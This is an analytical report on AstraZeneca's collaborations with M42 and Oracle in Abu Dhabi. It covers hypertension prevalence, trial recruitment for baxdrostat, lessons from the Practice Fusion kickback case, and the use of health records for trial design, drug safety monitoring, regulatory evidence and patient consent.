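AstraZeneca has worked for years with M42 and its predecessor, G42 Healthcare. In October 2021 it signed a declaration of collaboration with Abu Dhabi's Department of Health, which regulates health care in the emirate. Two months later it agreed to work with G42 Healthcare on clinical research and diagnostics (Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, *G42 Healthcare and AstraZeneca to collaborate on clinical research and diagnostics*, 2021). In June 2022 the two companies signed a letter of intent to expand that work (Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, *G42 Healthcare and AstraZeneca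 Sign Agreement to Advance Life Sciences*, 2022).

After the merger, the agreements turned to cancer and genetics. In 2024 M42 announced that AstraZeneca had chosen it as its preferred clinical genomics partner in the Middle East. M42 would test breast cancer patients' genes for a programme covering the UAE, Kuwait, Oman, Bahrain and Qatar. A 2025 agreement added liquid biopsies, blood tests that look for traces of a tumour's DNA. According to UAE Preferred's *M42 partners with AstraZeneca and SOPHiA GENETICS on cancer care*, testing would begin at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi and help doctors match patients with targeted treatments. AstraZeneca sells several targeted cancer drugs, so better diagnosis could increase its sales.

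The closest precedent is from January 2026, when AstraZeneca began working with Abu Dhabi Biobank, a joint project of the health department and M42 that stores biological samples and related data. M42's *Abu Dhabi Biobank and AstraZeneca Partner to Advance Precision Medicine* (2026) lists clinical development, real-world evidence and AI among the subjects the partners would explore. It also quotes an AstraZeneca executive as saying that local data would help identify patients at risk earlier. Much of what the company now proposes for hypertension was under discussion in Abu Dhabi nine months before the Oracle announcement.

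M42's links with Oracle are newer. In May 2025, Oracle, the Cleveland Clinic and G42 announced a partnership to build an AI-based health care platform for use worldwide, according to Cleveland Clinic (2025). M42 was not a named partner, but G42 part-owns it, and its best-known hospital carries the Cleveland Clinic's name. Mike Sicilia, now one of Oracle's two chief executives, represented the company at the announcement in Abu Dhabi.

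The unified patient record announced that November involved M42 directly, and Oracle said it would use its own hospital record software for it. A hypertension prompt could reach doctors the same way as the planned genetic advice. When a doctor opened a patient's file, the software would check the readings and prescriptions and show a suggestion if the patient's blood pressure was still high. The partners have not said they will build it this way.

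### How common high blood pressure is in the UAE

According to EconoTimes, M42 cited an estimate that 35% of people in the UAE have hypertension, but did not say when this was measured. The figure includes people whose treatment works, so it does not show how many people the programme would look for.

Published surveys mostly give somewhat lower figures.

| Study | People studied | Share with hypertension |
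|---|---|---|
| Hajat and colleagues (2012) | About 50,000 Emirati adults in Abu Dhabi, screened from 2008 to 2010 | 23% |
| Shah and colleagues (2015) | South Asian immigrant men in Al Ain, a city in Abu Dhabi emirate | 30.5% |
| Mamdouh and colleagues (2022) | Adults in Dubai, surveyed in 2019 | 32.5% |
| Bhagavathula and colleagues (2021) | Combined UAE studies | 31% |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from 27% to 36%, so M42's figure is at the high end but plausible. It is more plausible for adults than for all "people", since few children have high blood pressure. The Dubai survey found hypertension in 38% of men and 17% of women. Men greatly outnumber women in the UAE because so many migrant workers are men, and this imbalance raises the overall rate.

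The low figure from Abu Dhabi is the only one in the table that covers Emirati citizens alone, many of them young. Foreign residents make up nearly nine in ten of the UAE's population, according to *Abu Dhabi Wants Health Systems To See Disease Coming* (2026), a Health Policy Watch article. A rate measured among citizens is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many patients the emirate's clinics have.

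In *Prevalence, Awareness, Treatment, and Control of Hypertension in the United Arab Emirates*, Bhagavathula and colleagues estimate that 29% of people with hypertension knew they had it, 31% received treatment and 38% had their blood pressure under control. The share treated can exceed the share aware because these percentages come from different groups of studies. The interval for control is wide, from 19% to 57%.

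If the control figure refers to people on treatment, as it usually does, the rates suggest the following for 1,000 adults.

| Group | Adults per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Hypertension, untreated | 214 |
| Hypertension, treated but still high | 60 |
| Hypertension, treated and controlled | 36 |
| No hypertension | 690 |

Under the strict definition of uncontrolled hypertension, which covers only people being treated, the programme would look for 60 people in every 1,000. If it also counted untreated people, it would look for 274. Most of the 60 are already in a clinic's records with a diagnosis and a prescription, and some might suit a trial like BaxHTN fairly soon. Many of the other 214 would first need a diagnosis and months of ordinary treatment.

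Software can find people with untreated hypertension only if someone has measured their blood pressure and saved the result. About three-quarters of the South Asian men with hypertension in Al Ain did not know they had it. Labourers who rarely see a doctor are among the people the programme is least likely to find, even though they are especially likely to benefit from it.

Screening in workplaces and public places could reach some of them. A national campaign in 2025, in which M42 and its centres Healthpoint and HealthPlus took part, measured blood pressure more than 110,000 times across the UAE, beating its target (M42 (2025)). M42's announcement does not give the number of people who had high readings or were later treated. If clinics put the results into Malaffi, a simple database query, with no language model, could find people for follow-up who have had a high reading and no prescription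 since.

### Trials in the emirate

Abu Dhabi has recruited quickly for a trial before. In 2020 G42 Healthcare and the health department enrolled about 31,000 volunteers in a trial of a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine, most of them within about six weeks. Recruitment relied on publicity, walk-in centres and a public eager for a vaccine. Recruiting for a hypertension trial is much harder, because it needs people with a particular treatment history who will take tablets and attend visits for months.

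As a rough calculation, suppose AstraZeneca wants 100 participants from the emirate and 31% of those screened get through, as in BaxHTN. About 320 people would have to consent and attend a screening visit. If one in ten of those flagged did so, the software would have to flag about 3,200. Abu Dhabi has about four million residents, so many times that number should have uncontrolled blood pressure even under the strict definition, though only some would meet a trial's other criteria. AstraZeneca is more likely to run short of nurses who can call these people and explain a trial in Arabic, Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or Bengali.

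Keeping participants may also be difficult. A foreign worker's right to live in the UAE usually depends on having a job, and someone who loses that job may have to leave mid-trial. BaxHTN followed participants for about a year. Sponsors can plan for departures by enrolling extra people or arranging visits in another country, but they cannot predict from a records search who will leave.

AstraZeneca and Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi have a $50 million plan that includes trials in cardiovascular disease, so it could cover hypertension. Al Nowais reported the plan in the week of the Oracle agreement. At an assumed cost of $25,000 per participant, the money would pay for about 2,000 people, which would create demand for better recruitment.

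The health department signed its own agreements that week. مركز الاتحاد للأخبار named the other parties as Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug discovery company; WHOOP, which makes fitness trackers; Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi; and AstraZeneca. Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi and AstraZeneca may have signed one agreement together, possibly for the $50 million plan that The National reported three days later.

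No published account links either the $50 million plan or the department's agreements to the Oracle project. A link would make sense, because the sponsor, city and disease area are the same and M42 owns the hospital. For example, the software could help find patients at M42's other clinics who could be referred to Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. But the hospital's plan could go ahead with ordinary recruitment if the Oracle project never starts.

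The Abu Dhabi Future Health Summit explains the timing more simply. It ran from 20 to 22 October, and the health department organised it with M42 as one of the founding partners, according to Future Health (2026). AstraZeneca and Oracle announced their agreement on its first day. Companies often save announcements for such events, so several in one week need not be part of a common plan. The date is also weak evidence of how ready the hypertension programme was.

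AstraZeneca has also set up a centre for rare diseases with the health department and PureHealth, M42's main competitor. The centre's tasks include trials and real-world evidence, according to Department of Health – Abu Dhabi's *DoH, AstraZeneca, PureHealth activate Rare Diseases Center of Excellence in Abu Dhabi*. PureHealth runs the emirate's large public hospitals, so a hypertension search confined to M42's own clinics would miss patients who go only to those hospitals, unless the partners can use Malaffi.

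### AstraZeneca's new blood pressure drug

In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved baxdrostat, which AstraZeneca sells as Baxfendy, for high blood pressure. AstraZeneca acquired the drug in 2023 when it bought the American company CinCor Pharma for up to $1.8 billion, and has said that peak annual sales could exceed $5 billion.

AstraZeneca paid for BaxHTN, the main trial behind the approval. Its 796 participants took either a placebo or baxdrostat at one of two daily doses, on top of their usual drugs, and Flack and colleagues compared the groups' blood pressure after 12 weeks.

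| | Placebo | 1 mg | 2 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in systolic pressure (mmHg) | 5.8 | 14.5 | 15.7 |
| Fall beyond placebo (mmHg) | – | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Potassium above 6.0 mmol per litre | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

About 40% of the people on baxdrostat reached a systolic pressure below 130, compared with fewer than 20% on placebo. The main risk was high potassium, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, so patients need blood tests. The trial was too short and too small to show whether the drug prevents strokes or heart attacks. It probably does, because other research found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mmHg cuts the risk of a major cardiovascular event by about 10%, whichever common type of blood pressure drug a patient takes.

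BaxHTN also did not compare baxdrostat with spironolactone, the older drug that doctors would usually add at this point. In the British trial PATHWAY-2 (2015), spironolactone lowered systolic pressure by 8.7 mmHg more than placebo in people with resistant hypertension. The two results are not directly comparable, since PATHWAY-2 used readings taken at home and enrolled different patients, but they do not suggest that baxdrostat lowers blood pressure much more than spironolactone. Baxdrostat's advantage may be in side effects, because spironolactone interferes with sex hormones and can make men's breasts grow. Baxdrostat could be a real improvement for men who have had that problem, though for other patients the choice may depend on price.

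The American approval does not allow AstraZeneca to sell Baxfendy in the UAE, where the drug must be registered with the Emirates Drug Establishment, the federal medicines regulator. Neither EconoTimes nor Stan mentioned Baxfendy in reporting on the Abu Dhabi programme, so it is unclear from their reports whether doctors there can prescribe it yet. The programme could supply AstraZeneca with trial participants whether or not the drug is registered, but with few customers unless it is.

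Suppose the programme found 10,000 people with uncontrolled blood pressure, and 1,500 of them still had high readings after proper treatment with three older drugs. A trial might enrol 100 of them. The other 1,400 would be possible customers for Baxfendy, and at an assumed price of $2,000 a year, sales to them would be worth up to $2.8 million annually. That is tiny compared with AstraZeneca's revenue of more than $50 billion. The commercial value would come from repeating the programme in the United States and Europe, where the companies also want to work.

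AstraZeneca is also testing baxdrostat for other uses, including combined with its drug dapagliflozin for people who have both kidney disease and high blood pressure. So it still needs trial participants from this group, even though Baxfendy is already on sale in the United States. The same search can help with both recruitment and sales.

### The Practice Fusion case

A drug company has misused record software before. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic health records, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking just under $1 million in kickbacks from an opioid maker, which news reports identified as Purdue Pharma, in return for building an alert into its software.

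The alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain, then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids, the kind the company sold. It appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. According to the US Department of Justice, doctors who received it prescribed these drugs at a higher rate than those who did not. Practice Fusion had also let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and in some cases write the wording. Doctors using the software had no reason to suspect that the advice was funded from a marketing budget.

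The same choices would arise in a hypertension programme. Lowering the threshold from 140 to 130 would bring in many more patients. A message could favour spironolactone, the cheaper drug, by naming it, or recommend "a drug that acts on aldosterone", which would cover both spironolactone and Baxfendy. The software could show a trial invitation before or after the standard next step. A cardiologist could defend any of these options on medical grounds, so commercial influence would be harder to detect than it was with opioids.

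The cases also differ. Practice Fusion hid the payment and sold the alert as a way to increase prescriptions, whereas AstraZeneca has announced its involvement, and the stated aims are care and research. There is no evidence that AstraZeneca has paid for any alert or asked for one that favours its drug, and the software may not exist yet. The medical risk is also smaller, because the opioid alert encouraged the use of addictive drugs, while treating high blood pressure helps most people who now go untreated. However, AstraZeneca and Oracle have not disclosed their financial terms, so outsiders cannot tell who would pay Oracle and M42, or for what.

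### Reasons to let a drug company take part

AstraZeneca could fairly reply that guideline-based care mostly means old, cheap drugs made by other companies. The first three drugs that most patients need are available as generics, and many people in the UAE with high blood pressure take none of them. A programme that followed the guidelines closely would raise sales of these generics far more than sales of Baxfendy.

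The health benefit could also be large. If 10,000 people each have a 15% chance of a stroke, heart attack or similar event over the next ten years, about 1,500 of them would have one. Lowering their systolic pressure by 10 mmHg should cut the risk by about 19% and prevent roughly 285 of these events. Some unnecessary prescriptions of an expensive drug would be a modest drawback by comparison, and it would be a mistake to give up the programme just to avoid them.

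But a health system can get this benefit without a drug company or a language model. *Improved Blood Pressure Control Associated With a Large-Scale Hypertension Program* (Jaffe and colleagues, 2013) describes a programme in northern California run by Kaiser Permanente, an American health group, that raised the share of hypertension patients with controlled blood pressure from 44% in 2001 to 80% in 2009. Kaiser kept a list of everyone with the condition, gave doctors a simple treatment guideline, used cheap combination pills and offered short visits with medical assistants to check blood pressure. M42 could copy most of this with its own money. AstraZeneca's part is easier to justify if it pays for work that M42 would otherwise not do.

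Another reply is that the health system would be in charge, as Seema Verma of Oracle has said. This would be an improvement on Practice Fusion, where the software company and the drugmaker made the decisions. But it is only a partial answer in Abu Dhabi, because M42 has several agreements with AstraZeneca and could earn money from its trials. The health department, the natural supervisor, is also AstraZeneca's partner in several projects. So someone with no stake in the collaboration would have to do at least part of the checking.

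### Keeping care separate from promotion

The most useful safeguard would be to keep AstraZeneca out of the treatment advice. M42's doctors could choose the guideline, set the thresholds and write the messages, and publish all three with the date of every change. AstraZeneca would supply only the criteria for its trials, and the contracts would exclude its sales and marketing staff from the project.

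The messages could use generic names and list the standard options in the guideline's order. If a patient's pressure is still high on three drugs, the software might suggest spironolactone and separately mention an open trial and its sponsor. The doctor and patient could then discuss both. The software should also show suitable trials from AstraZeneca's competitors, some of which are developing drugs that work similarly to baxdrostat.

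Payments also need limits. AstraZeneca could pay M42 for the hours nurses spend on screening or a fixed fee for running the software, but not for each prescription, alert or diagnosis. Sponsors normally pay trial sites for each participant. To reduce the pressure this puts on treatment decisions, M42 could keep that money from the doctors who treat the patients and the team that writes the alerts.

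AstraZeneca's promise not to receive patients' identities does not cover counts of patients with uncontrolled blood pressure at each clinic, which contain no names. These counts would help the company choose trial sites, but its sales representatives could also use them to decide which doctors to visit. The contract should restrict the counts to research and forbid AstraZeneca from combining them with sales data.

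Finally, an outside auditor could compare prescribing at clinics that use the software with prescribing at similar clinics that don't. If 25% of patients with resistant hypertension received Baxfendy at the programme's clinics and 10% at the others, the auditor would need to find out why. Better diagnosis might explain some of the gap, but it should also raise the use of spironolactone. A rise in Baxfendy alone would be a warning sign, and M42 should agree in advance that the auditor can have the alert switched off.

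## Using the same records to design trials and monitor drug safety

AstraZeneca and Oracle also hope to use health records to plan trials and to watch for side effects after a drug goes on sale. Most of this work doesn't require contacting patients, so AstraZeneca could do it with Oracle's collection of de-identified American records. The companies have not described their methods. Oracle already advertises its data platform for monitoring safety, supporting applications to regulators and building "synthetic control arms", which are comparison groups made from records instead of trial volunteers.

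### Counting the patients each criterion excludes

A trial with unsuitable eligibility criteria may never enroll enough patients. *RECITE* (2026), a paper on revising these criteria, cites an analysis of 28,561 stopped trials in which the most common reason for stopping, at 37%, was having too few patients. To avoid this, an analyst can find everyone with the disease in a set of records, apply each draft criterion separately and count how many patients remain, then apply all the criteria together.

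In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) did this at the drug company Pfizer for a completed trial of dupilumab, an injected antibody that reduces inflammation. The trial tested the drug in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease usually caused by smoking. The researchers started with 388,051 American patients.

| Criterion, applied alone | Patients left | Share excluded |
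|---|---|---|
| Has had flare-ups before | 123,594 | 68% |
| No other lung disease | 124,418 | 68% |
| Diagnosed long enough ago | 220,727 | 43% |
| No abnormal laboratory results | 316,501 | 18% |
| No HIV infection | 386,146 | 0.5% |

Together, the 29 criteria that they could check left 4,333 people, or about 1%.

The sponsor then has to weigh what each criterion achieves. Dropping the HIV rule would hardly speed up recruitment. The rule on earlier flare-ups excludes two-thirds of patients, but the trial measured whether the drug prevents flare-ups, so people who rarely have them would add little information. The laboratory rule is a better one to loosen, if looser limits are safe.

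To find out, the analyst needs to know what happened to patients on either side of a limit. BaxHTN, for example, required a potassium level below 5.0. Among people who started spironolactone, which also raises potassium, an analyst could compare those who began at 4.8 to 4.9 with those who began at 5.0 to 5.1. If 3% of both groups later reached a dangerous level, the sponsor could consider raising the limit. If 3% of the lower group and 9% of the higher group did, it should keep the limit.

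### Trial Pathfinder

The best-known way of testing eligibility criteria against outcomes is Trial Pathfinder, software that Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford University and the drug company Genentech described in 2021 in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*. It imitates a completed trial using patient records. It selects patients who received either the trial's drug or the comparison treatment and who meet the trial's criteria. It then gives some patients more weight than others so that the two groups match in age, stage of disease and other recorded features.

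Next, the software calculates a hazard ratio, in this case the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on the comparison treatment. It repeats the calculation with different combinations of criteria to work out how much each criterion changes the hazard ratio on average. This average is called a Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.78 with only a kidney rule, 0.81 with only a stroke rule and 0.77 with both. The kidney rule lowers the ratio by 0.02 if the software adds it first and by 0.04 if the stroke rule is already there, so its Shapley value is −0.03. The stroke rule raises the ratio by 0.01 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.01 if it comes second, so its value is zero. Trial Pathfinder keeps criteria with negative values, which make the drug look more effective, and drops the rest, so it would keep the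 kidney rule and drop the stroke rule.

The team used the records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer from 280 American clinics, according to The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021). *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original trials' criteria. Dropping criteria by the Shapley rule more than doubled the eligible pool on average and lowered the hazard ratio by an average of 0.05, so many people the trials would have excluded seemed to benefit from the drugs. Zou told The Stanford Daily that strict laboratory limits exclude many women and older patients in particular.

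The Shapley rule measures survival, not side effects. To examine side effects, the team looked at 22 earlier cancer trials with over 11,500 patients. About the same share of patients withdrew because of side effects whether a trial's criteria were strict or loose, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021). This supports modest loosening, but everyone in those trials had met some set of criteria, so the comparison is little help in predicting how patients who are much sicker would fare. Zou said that researchers had sometimes copied criteria from earlier studies.

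### Later tests and criticisms

Cancer suited the method because researchers had already assembled large, well-organised sets of patient data, Zou says in *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022). Cancer studies could also use death as a clear outcome. Makgoeng and colleagues tried a version of the method on COPD and asthma, with the rate of flare-ups as the outcome. The table gives the flare-up rate on dupilumab as a fraction of the rate without it.

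| | COPD | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Records, all criteria they could check | 0.51 (4,333 people) | 0.48 (115,761 people) |
| Records, selected criteria only | 0.35 (118,739 people) | 0.43 (219,580 people) |

When Makgoeng and colleagues dropped criteria, the eligible pool grew 27-fold in COPD and almost doubled in asthma. By their own figures, the estimated effect in COPD changed by 31%, although they write that the estimated effects changed by less than 10%. The final COPD estimate, in the last row of the table, implies that dupilumab prevented 65% of flare-ups, whereas the randomised trial found that it prevented 23%.

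The method can be expected to exaggerate the drug's effect because it keeps the criteria that make the drug look better, whether the drug really works better in those patients or the improvement comes from chance or bias. A sponsor relying on the exaggerated effect could enrol far too few people. A trial planned around a ratio of 0.35 needs roughly a sixteenth as many patients as one planned around 0.77, so it would probably be much too small to detect the real effect.

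Makgoeng and colleagues also calculated the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden difference between the groups would have to be to explain their results. In COPD, it rose from 3.3 to 5.2 when they dropped criteria, which they took as reassuring. But the E-value depends only on how far an estimate is from showing no effect, so a biased estimate can have a higher E-value than an accurate one.

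The method also needs patients who have already taken the drug. AstraZeneca could not have tested BaxHTN's criteria on baxdrostat patients, because people then took the drug only in trials. It could have used spironolactone as a stand-in. Now that baxdrostat is on sale in the United States, AstraZeneca can use records of patients taking it to design later trials.

Other researchers doubt that written criteria matter as much as Trial Pathfinder suggests. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* notes that cancer patients in ordinary care often don't live as long as trial participants, and argues that strict criteria alone are unlikely to explain this. Doctors may also choose younger and healthier patients whatever the criteria allow. If they do, loosening the criteria will change who takes part less than the counts of eligible patients predict. Li, Lee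 and colleagues (2026) studied 22 types of cancer in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* and found that looser criteria made the eligible group more diverse but slightly worsened survival.

The Pragmatica-Lung trial has shown that a study with few eligibility restrictions can work. The American cancer research network SWOG ran it in advanced lung cancer and reports that the participants looked much like the US population. The trial compared a two-drug combination with standard treatment and found almost no difference in survival, with a hazard ratio of 0.99 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.22 (Lung-MAP). The researchers did not use Trial Pathfinder to choose the criteria. Nobody ran a stricter version alongside, so the combination may still help a narrower group.

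### How analysts look for rare harms

Trials are usually too small to find rare side effects. For example, about 530 people took baxdrostat in BaxHTN. If the drug seriously harmed one person in 10,000, a trial would have to give it to about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Regulators therefore collect reports of suspected side effects after approval. In the United States, a company must file safety reports every three months for the first three years and then once a year, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks for Input on Post-Market Drug Safety Reporting*. AstraZeneca must do this for Baxfendy whether or not it works with Oracle. But reports of suspected side effects do not show how many people took the drug or how many would have fallen ill anyway.

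Health records can supply both numbers. To check whether a new drug causes a suspected harm, an analyst picks an older drug for the same disease and finds people who have just started either one. They count the cases in each group, divide by that group's total time on treatment, and adjust for recorded differences such as age and kidney function. If the rate is clearly higher on the new drug, doctors read a sample of the files to confirm the diagnoses, and other researchers repeat the search elsewhere. The regulator can then add a warning, require a further study or, in the worst cases, take the drug off the market.

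In 2024 Jimena Hathaway and colleagues searched the records of a Boston eye hospital for NAION, a rare loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can cause blindness. Among patients with diabetes, they found it in 17 of 194 people prescribed semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, and in 6 of 516 prescribed other diabetes drugs. After adjustment, the rate was about four times as high on semaglutide.

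Those patients had all seen specialists in eye and nerve disease, so the study could not show how common the harm was among ordinary users. Larger studies put the increase at about twofold, so the first search had overstated it. In June 2025 the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect of semaglutide, affecting up to one in 10,000 users. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of a rare eye condition, presumably NAION, with semaglutide's class of drugs, according to RAPS's *This Week*.

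### Why records raise false alarms

The most common problem is confounding, which occurs when patients on two drugs differ in a way that affects the outcome. Doctors will probably prescribe Baxfendy mainly to people whose blood pressure has stayed high on other drugs, and these people already have a higher risk of stroke. Suppose 3% of patients with severe hypertension and 1% of those with mild hypertension have a stroke each year, whichever drug they take. If 80% of Baxfendy users have severe hypertension, but only 20% of people on an older drug do, then 2.6% of all Baxfendy users and 1.4% of all those on the older drug will have a stroke each year. Baxfendy would appear to almost double the risk of stroke even though it had no effect on it.

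An analyst can correct this by comparing severe cases with other severe cases, but only if the records show which cases are severe. A hospital may lack the home blood pressure readings needed to identify them.

Testing can also produce a false signal. Doctors know that baxdrostat can raise potassium, so they will order more blood tests for people who take it. They will then find more high potassium levels, including mild cases that would have gone unnoticed in people taking another drug.

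Incomplete follow-up can make a drug look more or less harmful than it is. Suppose two drugs carry the same risk of stroke. If patients on the first mostly attend a large hospital that records 90% of their strokes, and patients on the second attend small clinics that learn of only 60%, the first drug will seem to carry about 50% more risk than the second. If the records miss the same share of strokes in both groups, the comparison remains fair but strokes look rarer than they are. When a patient stops appearing in the records, the data may also not show whether they died at home or moved away.

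Searching for many harms at once adds to the false alarms. An AI agent that checked one drug against 500 possible harms, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, would flag about 25 by chance even if the drug were harmless. Analysts can use a stricter threshold, but they will miss more real harms.

A study of AstraZeneca's own drug dapagliflozin shows how wrong such an analysis could be. Li and colleagues used Mayo Clinic records to try to reproduce DAPA-HF, a randomised heart failure trial. The trial had 4,744 patients and found that dapagliflozin reduced deaths, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The records gave 1.68, which would mean a higher death rate on the drug. Only 149 of the 9,014 patients had taken it, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 3.41, which is compatible with either benefit or serious harm. The group also seems to have included many people whom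 DAPA-HF would have excluded, since the records list 30% as having had a recent stroke.

The researchers then used software to divide the patients by how they were likely to respond. Dapagliflozin appeared to cut the death rate by 80% in one group and to multiply it by 6.7 in the other. The two groups together contain every patient in the study, so the researchers apparently tested the division on the same patients whose deaths they had used to create it. Testing it this way can produce a large difference between the groups even if the drug works equally well in everyone. Li and colleagues propose using such results to choose eligibility criteria, but a sponsor that did so here would exclude 60% of the patients on very weak evidence.

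### What regulators accept

Regulators call conclusions drawn from real-world data "real-world evidence". According to the FDA, applications for 35 drugs, vaccines and biologics (medicines made from living material) have included such evidence since 2016, or about four a year. So have more than 250 successful applications for medical devices.

One obstacle was that the FDA wanted data on each individual patient so that its staff could check the analysis. Its August 2023 guidance repeated this expectation, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Removes a Major Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Reviews*. In December 2025 the agency announced that it would no longer always require identifiable patient data. The change applied only to certain device applications, although the press release's headline also mentioned drugs. For drugs, the FDA said that it "intends to consider" new guidance.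 Eglovitch (2025) explains in *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* that reviewers will judge the strength of the evidence case by case.

In November 2026 the FDA was still asking for ideas on how drug companies could more easily submit patient-level data, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*. AstraZeneca should therefore expect to need such data for a drug application, so its contract with Oracle would have to let it share them with the agency.

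A 2020 scandal showed why reviewers need access to the underlying patient records as well as summary figures. The Lancet published a study, supposedly based on the records of 96,032 Covid-19 patients, that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization paused part of a trial. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, then refused to let independent reviewers see the records, and the journal retracted the paper within two weeks of publication.

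Companies can also ask the FDA for advice before they finish designing a study. Its Advancing Real-World Evidence Program covers new uses, patient groups and doses for approved drugs, as well as studies the agency requires after approval. The last deadline for applications is 31 March 2027, according to Becaris Publishing, so AstraZeneca and Oracle would have little time to apply.

The EMA runs DARWIN EU, a network that covers the records of well over 100 million people across Europe. The agency sends a question to the hospitals, insurers and other bodies that hold the data, and they run the analysis themselves and return only totals. They store their data in OMOP, a format that Oracle also offers, so AstraZeneca could in principle run much of the same code on their data and Oracle's.

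The EMA mostly uses these studies to learn how common a disease is, how doctors use a medicine and whether a suspected harm is real. It decides case by case whether to accept records as evidence that a drug works, and does so mainly when a randomised trial would be impractical, for example because the disease is too rare for a company to recruit two groups.

### When a trial still needs randomisation

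Records are often better at revealing unexpected harms than at proving benefits, because doctors can't take a harm they don't expect into account when they choose a drug. Before 2024, few doctors would have considered a patient's risk of NAION when prescribing semaglutide, so their choices were less likely to distort the comparison. But doctors do prescribe blood pressure drugs according to the risk of stroke, which the drugs are meant to reduce, so their choices can distort a comparison of stroke rates. Random assignment removes this problem because chance decides who gets the drug, which balances the groups on average, even for things that nobody recorded.

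Bias in the records also matters less when a drug's effect is large. Lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg should reduce serious cardiovascular events by about a fifth. The confounding in the Baxfendy example was several times larger than that, so records could not establish whether Baxfendy prevents strokes unless the analyst had removed nearly all the bias. By contrast, if a drug shrank tumours in half of patients with a cancer that almost never shrinks untreated, moderate bias would not change the conclusion.

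In a trial with a synthetic control arm, also called an external control arm, everyone receives the new drug, and an analyst selects similar patients from records for comparison. This design works best for large effects. The records must contain the data needed to apply the trial's criteria and measure its main outcome, and few do. *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms* examined 379 breast cancer trials without a control group. German health records could have supplied one for only ten of them, and linking four kinds of data would have raised this to 17. *Target trial emulation in oncology* found a similar gap in studies that imitate cancer trials. Studies using only insurance claims and health records typically reproduced 20% of the original criteria, compared with 62% for studies using disease registries or linked data.

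A drug company can also combine the two approaches by assigning patients at random and following them through routine records. AstraZeneca did this in DAPA-MI, a trial of dapagliflozin that enrolled 4,017 people in Sweden and Britain after a heart attack and used national heart registries to help recruit and follow them. Using existing data made the trial simpler to run, but too few participants died or went to hospital with heart failure to show a difference in those outcomes.

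### The continuous learning model

In 2007, the US Institute of Medicine was already promoting the continuous learning model, in which research and routine care inform each other, under the name "learning health system". In Oracle's announcement, AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, spoke of generating evidence "continuously across the lifecycle of a medicine".

Records of patients with hypertension might show that many stop improving after their second drug. M42 could then randomly choose some clinics to receive a software prompt that suggests a third drug earlier, and leave the others as they are. After six months, it would compare how many patients in each group had reached their target blood pressure and how many had developed side effects. If the prompt helped, every clinic could adopt it, and the new records would show whether the benefit lasted and which patients still had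 high blood pressure. AstraZeneca could plan its next trial around those patients.

The random assignment is important because software that changes care also changes the records it learns from. Suppose a prompt recommends a potassium test for everyone on Baxfendy. Reported potassium problems will rise, and a program that searches the records for harms may flag this as a new danger. Or suppose the software recommends a drug mainly to patients it predicts will do well. Those patients probably will do well, and the next version of the software may attribute their results to the drug. Keeping some clinics or patients on the old approach would let M42 detect both mistakes, though it would delay the new approach for people who might have benefited.

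## Privacy, consent and the law

AstraZeneca says it will use de-identified data and will not learn who the patients are. M42 says researchers would contact or enrol patients only under approved study rules and with documented consent, EconoTimes reported. Each project must also pass legal, privacy and ethics checks, according to Stan, and pharmaphorum wrote that the companies want to set up projects with local governments to make sure they follow the rules. These promises cover the data AstraZeneca receives and the point when a researcher approaches a patient, but not the step in between, when software searches named records for people to invite.

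### What the promises leave open

The partners have not said who would run that search. In Abu Dhabi it could be nurses at an M42 hospital, staff of M42's research company IROS, or Oracle engineers who maintain the software. A patient might accept a search by the nurses, who already work with these files, but object to one by the others.

M42's wording on consent could mean two things. If patients must consent before a researcher contacts them, either their own doctor has to raise the trial first or M42 has to rely on a general form the patients signed when they registered. If consent applies only to enrolment, a researcher could phone someone who has never heard of the search. In both cases, the software could read a patient's file before anyone asks for the patient's consent.

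Asking every patient for consent first would be impractical. In the earlier example of 100,000 patients, 1,000 of them eligible, staff would need answers from 99,000 people who could not join the trial. Letting patients opt out would take much less work. If 5% did so, and they were as likely to be eligible as the rest, the search would lose 50 eligible people, half as many as software with 90% sensitivity would miss. The loss would matter more if people from one ethnic group opted out more often than others. AstraZeneca, Oracle and M42 have not announced an opt-out, and Oracle did not mention consent in its October release.

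Patients who want to object may not know whom to ask. Oracle's research privacy policy, updated on 24 November, covers only studies that Oracle runs itself (Oracle, 2026). If a customer decides how to use the data, Oracle processes it on the customer's behalf and refers patients to that customer, which for a hypertension search would probably be the hospital.

US senator Ron Wyden (2025) wrote to Seema Verma to ask whether Oracle's patient portal lets people opt out of record sharing, hide their records from other organisations and see who has opened them. Epic had recently added similar controls at Wyden's urging. The letter was about sharing between health care providers, so even all of these controls might not stop a hospital from searching its own files for trial candidates.

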